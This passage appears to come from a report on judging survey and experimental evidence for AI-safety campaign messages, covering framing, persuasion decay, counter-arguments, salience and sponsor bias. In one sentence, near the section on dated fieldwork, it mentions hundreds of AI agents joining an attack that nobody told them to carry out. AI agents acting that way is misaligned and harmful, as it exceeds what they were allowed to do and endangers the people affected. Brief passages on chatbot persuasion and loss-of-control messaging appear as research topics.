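The billionaire result is promising, since few political statements appeal to majorities of both Green and Reform voters. But the question as quoted doesn't mention AI, so someone who wants to tax billionaires more heavily could choose that answer without having any opinion about AI models. Support also differed by 35 points between Green and Reform voters, so the message would be popular with both groups but not equally.

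Diffusion suggests that this framing may work better than consumer protection, but all respondents chose between the same two statements, and neither was about consumer protection. A direct test would ask everyone about the same law on testing AI models. One random group would first read that billionaires shouldn't be the only people deciding how safe AI needs to be, and another would read that companies owe their customers a safe product. Including large numbers of Green and Reform voters would show whether the billionaire argument persuades both groups or only describes what they already believe.

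The experiment on naming a rival country is better evidence, because it compares how far a change of wording moved each party. Naming China raised the figure by 16 points among Reform voters and lowered it by 3 among Greens, so the two effects differed by 19 points. The report doesn't give the number of voters for each party in each group, but its overall vote shares suggest about 210 Reform voters and 150 Greens. With those numbers and allowing for the survey's heavy weighting, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 40 points.

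The difference is clearer in the share who answered "extremely important", which rose from 24% to 48% among Reform voters when the question named China, but only from 12% to 13% among Greens. Together, the results make it likely that the wording affected Reform voters more. This is one of the few pieces of evidence about AI that show opinion moving more in one party than in another.

Diffusion has only weak evidence for its stronger claim that naming the wrong country to the wrong audience "backfires". A 3-point fall among about 300 Green voters could easily be due to chance, and the 8-point fall among people who voted Green in 2024 comes from an even smaller group.

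Persuasive messages usually affect supporters of different parties in similar ways, but here the parties responded very differently. The added words contain little information and hardly any argument, so they may have worked more like a party cue, a signal of which political side the question belonged to. They also raised support for building British AI, not for making it safe, so a China message that excites Reform voters could make them more impatient with safety tests.

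The choice of speaker could divide British voters too. In the same survey, 44% of Reform voters but only 3% of Green voters had a favourable view of Elon Musk.

Diffusion also played recordings of five policy messages to everyone in the survey and asked them to rate each from 0 to 100. A message about keeping AI under human control scored 70, behind messages on copyright (75), an independent regulator (73) and workers (72), and ahead of one on innovation (67). Extinction messages also did poorly in American rankings, but the gaps here are modest. Several focus-group members dismissed the idea of losing control of AI, and one said people could just "pull the plug out".

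The message about a regulator is the closest of the five to a public-safety message, because it proposed powers to test and switch off unsafe systems. Diffusion had divided people into six groups by their attitudes to AI. As the recording ended, the groups' average dial readings were within 2 points of each other, which Diffusion takes as a sign of consensus. But when people rated the message afterwards, the scores ranged from 61 in the group with the least settled views to 79 in the most alarmed group. Neither the dial readings nor the ratings show whether the message changed anyone's support for a regulator.

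### Do security messages work on officials?

Campaigners often aim security messages at groups that ordinary surveys hardly reach, such as legislators, their staff, and military and intelligence officials. A message that has no effect on the public could still be worth using if it persuaded the chair of a defence committee.

Local politicians are easier to survey than national ones. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

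| Thought AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |

Republican officials moved much further than Democratic ones, and the gap between the parties halved. Democrats had less room to move, which may partly explain this. The change also can't be attributed to a message, because a lot happened that year and nobody controlled what the officials read.

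The two parties agreed more about what effects AI would have than about what to do. If Republican officials already expect much the same harms as Democrats, the disagreement may be about whether government rules would help, and describing the dangers in more detail may not persuade them.

Hatz and colleagues also found that 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Officials answered "don't know" most often about international conflict (26%) and the chance of a war between great powers (24%). Those with no settled opinion on these subjects might be open to a security briefing. But they might equally have no opinion because defence isn't part of running a county, so the result may not apply to Congress or the Pentagon.

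Coppock repeated his flat-tax experiment with 518 policy professionals, including congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. Reading the article moved Republicans by 0.52 points and Democrats by 0.29 on the seven-point scale, about half as far as it moved the online volunteers. The professionals also began much further apart, with about 2.5 points between the parties compared with just over 1 among the volunteers. So the argument still moved people who knew a lot about politics, though their knowledge may have made them harder to move.

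That experiment was about tax, and Hatz and colleagues didn't test any messages, so neither study supports the common claim that security framing wins over defence audiences. ControlAI's success with British lawmakers doesn't support it either, because its campaign mixed a security message with an extinction message. The claim remains untested without an experiment that compares a security message with another message among defence officials.

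People who spend their careers assessing threats may take a danger more seriously when it is described in familiar terms. But they may also notice weak evidence sooner than the public would, or conclude that their own side needs more powerful AI. These guesses are all reasonable, but even insiders' guesses aren't a substitute for a test. Campaigners' instincts about generals may be no better than politicians' instincts about voters. In the foreword to *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report on arguments about AI by the British consultancy Teneo, a former chairman of the Conservative Party recalls that politicians' instincts about what would persuade voters often revealed as much about the politicians as about the voters.

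Testing messages on officials is difficult partly because there are so few of them. Congress has 535 voting members. Even if all of them took part, a two-group experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 12 percentage points. If one in five took part, the difference would have to be about 27 points, and the sample would be too small to compare the parties.

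A tester can get more data from a small group by asking each person to judge several pairs of proposals, as Lundgren and Tallberg did with the public. Testers can also try messages on congressional staff, who outnumber members and often decide what a member reads.

Or a campaign could measure what offices do instead of what they say in a survey. It could email 500 congressional offices to offer a briefing on the same testing bill. A random half of the emails would open with the danger to national security, and the other half with the danger to public safety. If 20% of offices accepted after the security email and 10% after the public-safety email, the difference would be 10 percentage points, give or take about 6. The briefing should be real, and both emails should be true. The campaign would have to send all the emails at once, because staff in different offices talk to each other.

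Military and intelligence officials are even harder to reach, since many can't discuss their work with a pollster. Retired officers could stand in for them in an early test, but serving officers answer to a chain of command and have budgets to defend, and either could make them respond differently.

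## Judging whether a survey result will hold in public debate

Suppose a survey finds that a security-threat message beat its rivals and raised support for a testing law by six points. Research on other political messages suggests that one such result isn't enough to justify spending a campaign's whole budget on the message, but that a campaigner's own instincts about what will work are also a poor guide.

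### Guesses, ratings and experiments

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured how much each of 172 real messages changed opinion among 23,167 people. The messages covered 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They then asked 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the results. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the professionals did barely better than chance and no better than the general public. More experienced professionals did no better than the rest.

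Experts did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 people forecast how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Academics and practitioners made more accurate forecasts than laypeople, but every group overestimated the messages' effects. An expert's ranking of messages may therefore be useful, but her estimate of each message's effect is probably too high.

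Asking the audience to rate messages isn't reliable either. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated short messages about COVID-19 precautions, and several scored well. The researchers then tested four messages in randomised experiments, and none consistently beat a standard public health message. One looked better at first, so they repeated the experiment about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, and its advantage was no longer significant. The same caution applies to MaxDiff rankings of AI messages, which also record what people pick as compelling.

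Randomised experiments do better, though they also have limits. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments on 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 and by about one point in 2020. The advertisements' true effects typically differed from the average by about half its size, so choosing a good one was worthwhile.

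The researchers couldn't find a rule for writing a successful advertisement. They coded the advertisements for tone, speaker, emotion, use of facts and much else, and looked for features that predicted success in every type of election they could compare. They found only one out of a possible 39. In both 2020 contests, "pushy" advertisements were better at making people like the candidate, but not at winning votes.

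That casts doubt on a claim such as "security framing beats consumer framing", which is this kind of rule. It is safer to claim that one particular advertisement beat another last month. When Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed other experiments that had retested policy advertisements after six months, the advertisements that did better in the first test also tended to do better in the second.

The researchers also simulated how many votes testing would add for a Senate campaign. With $1 million, a campaign would win about 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it. With $5 million, it would win about 25,000 without testing and 15,197 more with it. The researchers assumed that an advertisement twice as good in a survey is also twice as good on television, which they say nobody has tested. So a reader should ask whether a published result comes from guesses, ratings or a randomised experiment,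 and whether anybody has tested the winning message outside a survey.

### Fading effects

A single message loses much of its effect within days. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock 2017) reports 18 experiments in which people answered questions right after seeing a message and again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained.

His explanation treats a person's answer as a weighted sum of considerations:

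answer = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each c is how strongly a consideration favours the policy, and each w is how much weight the person gives it. Pure framing raises one of the weights. Someone who already knows that AI could help terrorists might give that danger more weight after reading a security message. For someone who didn't know, the same message adds a new consideration to the sum. Coppock expected added weight to fade faster than new information, and the results were consistent with this. The treatments he expected to last, which were mostly informative, kept 58% of their effect, compared with 18% for those he expected to fade.

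One of Coppock's experiments framed a gun-control question as a matter of either public safety or individual rights. The framing had a large immediate effect. Ten days later he found none, but the estimate is so imprecise that more than half of the effect could have survived.

Other researchers have followed people for longer. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a study of 2,588 people, some of whom received one climate message and some three. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a follow-up with people a month after a chatbot had argued with them about British politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and recontacted people after a median of ten months.

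| Study | What people received | Time until the later survey | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock | Various messages, 18 experiments | 10 days | 44% |
| Coppock | Newspaper opinion pieces | 10 days, then 30 days | 52%, then 50% |
| *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* | One climate message | 1 week | 32% |
| *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* | Three climate messages | 1 week | 83% |
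| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Conversation with a chatbot | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with a chatbot | About 10 months | 15% (1.9 of 12.9 points) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with a person | About 10 months | 5% (0.4 of 7.3 points) |

The opinion pieces lost about half their effect in ten days and then hardly any more in the next twenty. Repeating the climate messages helped for a while, but it didn't make them more persuasive initially. After eight weeks, only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded, whether they had received one message or three. These studies cover different subjects, so they give only a rough idea of what would happen to a message about AI.

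If the campaigner's six-point effect fades at Coppock's average rate, 2.6 points will remain after ten days. That fading matters a great deal if she plans to use the message a year before an election, and much less if Congress votes tomorrow.

A good report includes a second survey and states how many people returned for it and what share of the effect remained, with its margin of error. To have an 80% chance of detecting 2.6 points, a tester would need about 5,700 people in each group to return. A smaller study may find that the effect is "no longer significant" when it has too few people to tell whether the effect lasted. Coppock cites an earlier experiment in which a framing effect fell from 0.71 to 0.41 points on a seven-point scale and only about half of the sample returned. The 0.41 was not clearly different from either zero or 0.71.

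### Messages that meet a reply

In a real debate, somebody will answer a safety message by warning that China will win the AI race. An experiment in which people read only the safety message can't show whether it still persuades them after they hear that warning.

Chong and Druckman argued in *Framing public opinion in competitive democracies* (2007) that one-sided experiments of this kind had exaggerated the importance of framing. They wrote two arguments for each side of an issue, one strong and one weak, and gave people different combinations. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people saw it. Competing arguments changed the effects of framing but did not remove them.

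The same design would work for AI. In the invented results below, six groups read different texts and then say whether they support a testing law.

| What people read | Support for the law | Gain from the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | – |
| Security-threat message | 62% | +8 |
| Public-safety message | 59% | +5 |
| China reply only | 46% | – |
| Security-threat message and China reply | 48% | +2 |
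| Public-safety message and China reply | 51% | +5 |

The security message does better than the public-safety message when opponents don't reply, but worse when they do, perhaps because it gets people thinking about foreign enemies and so makes them more receptive to the argument about China. A campaigner who expects opponents to buy advertisements should choose the public-safety message.

The experiment needs a group that reads only the China reply. Without it, the tester could only compare 51% with 54% and would conclude that the public-safety message had failed, when it had recovered five of the eight points lost to the reply. Half of the people who read both texts should see the reply first, since a campaigner can't count on speaking first. The experiment would also need about 4,400 people in each group to tell 51% from 48% reliably.

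The reply that China will build dangerous AI anyway is also an argument that an American law won't work. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review that combined earlier experiments, found that evidence that a policy doesn't work lowers support about as much as evidence that it works raises it. Most of those experiments gave people only one side, so the review doesn't show how people respond when they hear both. But a safety message probably needs to explain what a testing law would achieve even if China had no such law.

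When a report says that a message survived an opposing argument, the reader should check what that argument was. Engagious, for example, listed no claim about China in the opposing script of its dial tests. A message's success against that script is weak evidence that it would hold up against the China argument, which lobbyists use most.

### AI as a voting issue

Voters can agree with a message and remember it but still base their vote on another issue. The *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll by the news site Puck and the research firm Echelon Insights, asked 1,004 likely voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, and then the second biggest.

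| Issue | First choice | First or second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 45% |
| Political corruption | 17% | 30% |
| Jobs and the economy | 9% | 22% |
| National security | 4% | 9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2% | 4% |

Few voters put either AI or national security near the top of their concerns, so calling AI a national-security threat is unlikely to tie it to an issue people vote on. The cost of living would be a much better issue to tie it to, but it is hard to see how an honest message about bioweapons could make that connection.

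The 4% is a low estimate of how many people care about AI, because each person could name only two issues. A voter who fears that AI will take her job might well choose "Jobs and the economy". The poll also took place in early July, before the details of the Hugging Face break-in came out.

However, another result in the same poll supports the same conclusion. When voters rated President Trump's handling of AI, 22% were unsure, compared with only 3% for the economy, immigration or foreign policy. Many people evidently hadn't thought about AI as something a president could handle well or badly.

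Salience questions are easy to get wrong. In one of the questions it labelled "salience", the FrameWorks Institute asked people to rank data security, online harassment, misinformation on social media, internet addiction, cybersecurity and bias in AI by personal importance. A person could rank bias in AI first and still not consider it when voting. The institute also asked whether people would favour a candidate who supported independent assessments of AI. That is closer to a vote, but the two candidates in the question differed only on that point.

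A salience question should include the issues that decide elections in its list, and it should come before any other questions about AI, as it did in Puck's poll. To show that a message raises salience, a tester also has to compare people who read it with people who didn't. If 4% of the control group names AI, about 550 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a message that raises that to 8%.

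Teaching people more may not make them more likely to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the kinds of conversation that taught people more also changed their opinions more, but didn't produce more petition signatures.

A message can be useful even when its issue has low salience. Legislators sometimes pass a popular law that few people would base their vote on, particularly if nobody powerful objects. But technology companies object to many AI laws, and a legislator who sides with them risks little if only 4% of voters are paying attention.

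### Sponsors and selective release

In March 2026, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that includes actors, musicians and writers, gave the results of a poll exclusively to the news site Semafor. Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that support for AI guardrails and for protecting copyright was among the most bipartisan opinions in the country. Both were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition called its concern "a vote-moving issue".

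The sponsor had an obvious interest in the result, since AI threatens its members' jobs, but that doesn't make the result wrong. Fox News and AP-NORC, which don't represent artists, have also found that Americans put safety ahead of competition with China. But the headline makes it sound as if respondents chose between the two, when Jones describes only a comparison of how popular separate opinions were.

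"Guardrails" is also vague. A songwriter may take it to mean paying for the music AI companies train on, and a biologist may take it to mean testing whether a model can help make a virus. The article's text doesn't give the question, so a reader can't tell which meaning respondents had in mind. It also doesn't give the sample size or the dates of the interviews.

The claim about votes has the least evidence behind it, even though it requires the most. To support it, the coalition would have to show that AI changes which candidate people choose, for example by randomly varying candidates' positions on AI. High support and strong feelings don't show this. Four months later, only 4% of voters in Puck's poll named AI as one of their top two issues.

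A sponsor can also mislead people by testing many messages and publishing only the best result, even if it reports that result accurately. Suppose it tests ten messages on 500 people each, against a control group of the same size, and every message truly adds three points. Through luck alone, the best-looking message will on average appear to add more than six points, over twice its real effect. There is no sign that the Human Artistry Campaign did this, but readers of any single result should ask how many other messages were tested. The best protection is to test the winning message again on new people, as in the test that overturned the COVID result.

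Puck's poll is a good model of openness because its published results include the wording of every question, the question order and the number of people who answered each one. Hewitt and colleagues went further by analysing every experiment that met their criteria, so no campaign could hide an embarrassing result. Four of them had a financial interest in Swayable, the company that ran the experiments, and Swayable stands to gain from their finding that campaigns should spend more than a tenth of their media budgets on testing. They disclosed this interest, and their agreement with Swayable let them publish whatever they concluded.

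Most campaign experiments stay private. The AI industry's political committees do not appear to have published any message tests, although they have the money and a strong reason to run them. The public evidence therefore comes largely from groups that want stricter rules, and nobody outside the industry knows which reply to their arguments does best in the industry's own tests. A campaigner can reasonably guess from the advertisements the committees keep paying to run, and should use those as the opposing argument in her own experiment.

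A survey result deserves more trust when it disappoints the people who funded or ran the survey, as extinction's last place in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues did.

### Old fieldwork in new reports

A report may come out years after its survey was conducted. The FrameWorks Institute published its study in May 2026 but ran the three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The first began four months before the release of ChatGPT.

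The same document says that discussion groups in August 2023 helped refine messages for the experiments, which conflicts with its stated end date of March 2023 for the last experiment. Some of the experiments may therefore be more recent than the stated dates. But according to the document, all testing ended in August 2024, nearly two years before publication and before most people had heard of AI agents.

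The questions are also dated. One set measured "misconceptions" about AI and counted agreement with "AI does not need human input" as one. That was sensible in 2022. In 2026, after hundreds of AI agents had joined an attack that nobody had told them to carry out, someone who agreed might be exaggerating but might also be responding to news of the attack. A message that lowered agreement would have looked like a success in the original study, but it could now leave people less prepared to hear about loss of control.

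The messages in the experiments also focused on explaining AI and AI bias, so the study's results wouldn't apply to questions about catastrophe even if they were recent. The study is still a useful model of method because it includes the full messages and questions, so anyone could run them again.

Survey results don't become outdated at a fixed age. The advertisements that kept their ranking for six months suggest that a result can last for part of an election campaign, but the features that predicted success in 2018 mostly failed to do so in 2020. A reader should check when the interviews took place and what has happened since. An AI survey result from June 2026 may already need repeating by the autumn, because the Hugging Face break-in happened in between.

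### Side effects

Even a message that passes all of these checks may change opinions the tester didn't ask about. A security-threat message presents AI as something like a weapon. People who accept that may want the government to control it, but they may also want their own country to have more of it, or to keep it secret.

A security message could also encourage secrecy, a danger that is easier to miss. If a model's abilities threaten the nation, publishing its safety test results could look like helping the enemy. The message might therefore win support for a federal testing law while weakening support for California's law, which requires leading companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It could also lead to a testing law under which outside researchers never see the results.

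A tester would need a separate question for each side effect. These are invented, and each includes a cost.

| Possible side effect | Question |
|---|---|
| Racing | Should the United States build more powerful AI as fast as it can, even if that leaves less time for safety testing? |
| Military build-up | Should the armed forces use AI in more weapons, even if commanders have less time to check its decisions? |
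| Secrecy | Should the government keep the results of AI safety tests secret, even if independent scientists then can't check them? |
| Less cooperation | Should the United States refuse to share safety research with China, even if that makes an accident there more likely? |

Zhang and Dafoe's questions covered military investment and cooperation with China. Diffusion's questions covered the development of British AI, but they tested a few words about a rival, not a warning about AI itself.

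Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a security message about AI makes people want more secrecy. The FrameWorks Institute did ask whether the law should make companies publish details of their data and independent audits of it. A fall in support for those rules after a security message would have been a warning sign, but the institute tested no security messages. Its policy questions also didn't cover racing.

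When a report does include such questions, "no significant side effect" may only mean that the survey was too small to detect one. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about six points. A message that raised support for a testing law by six points could also have raised support for racing by five, and the report would probably record only the first.
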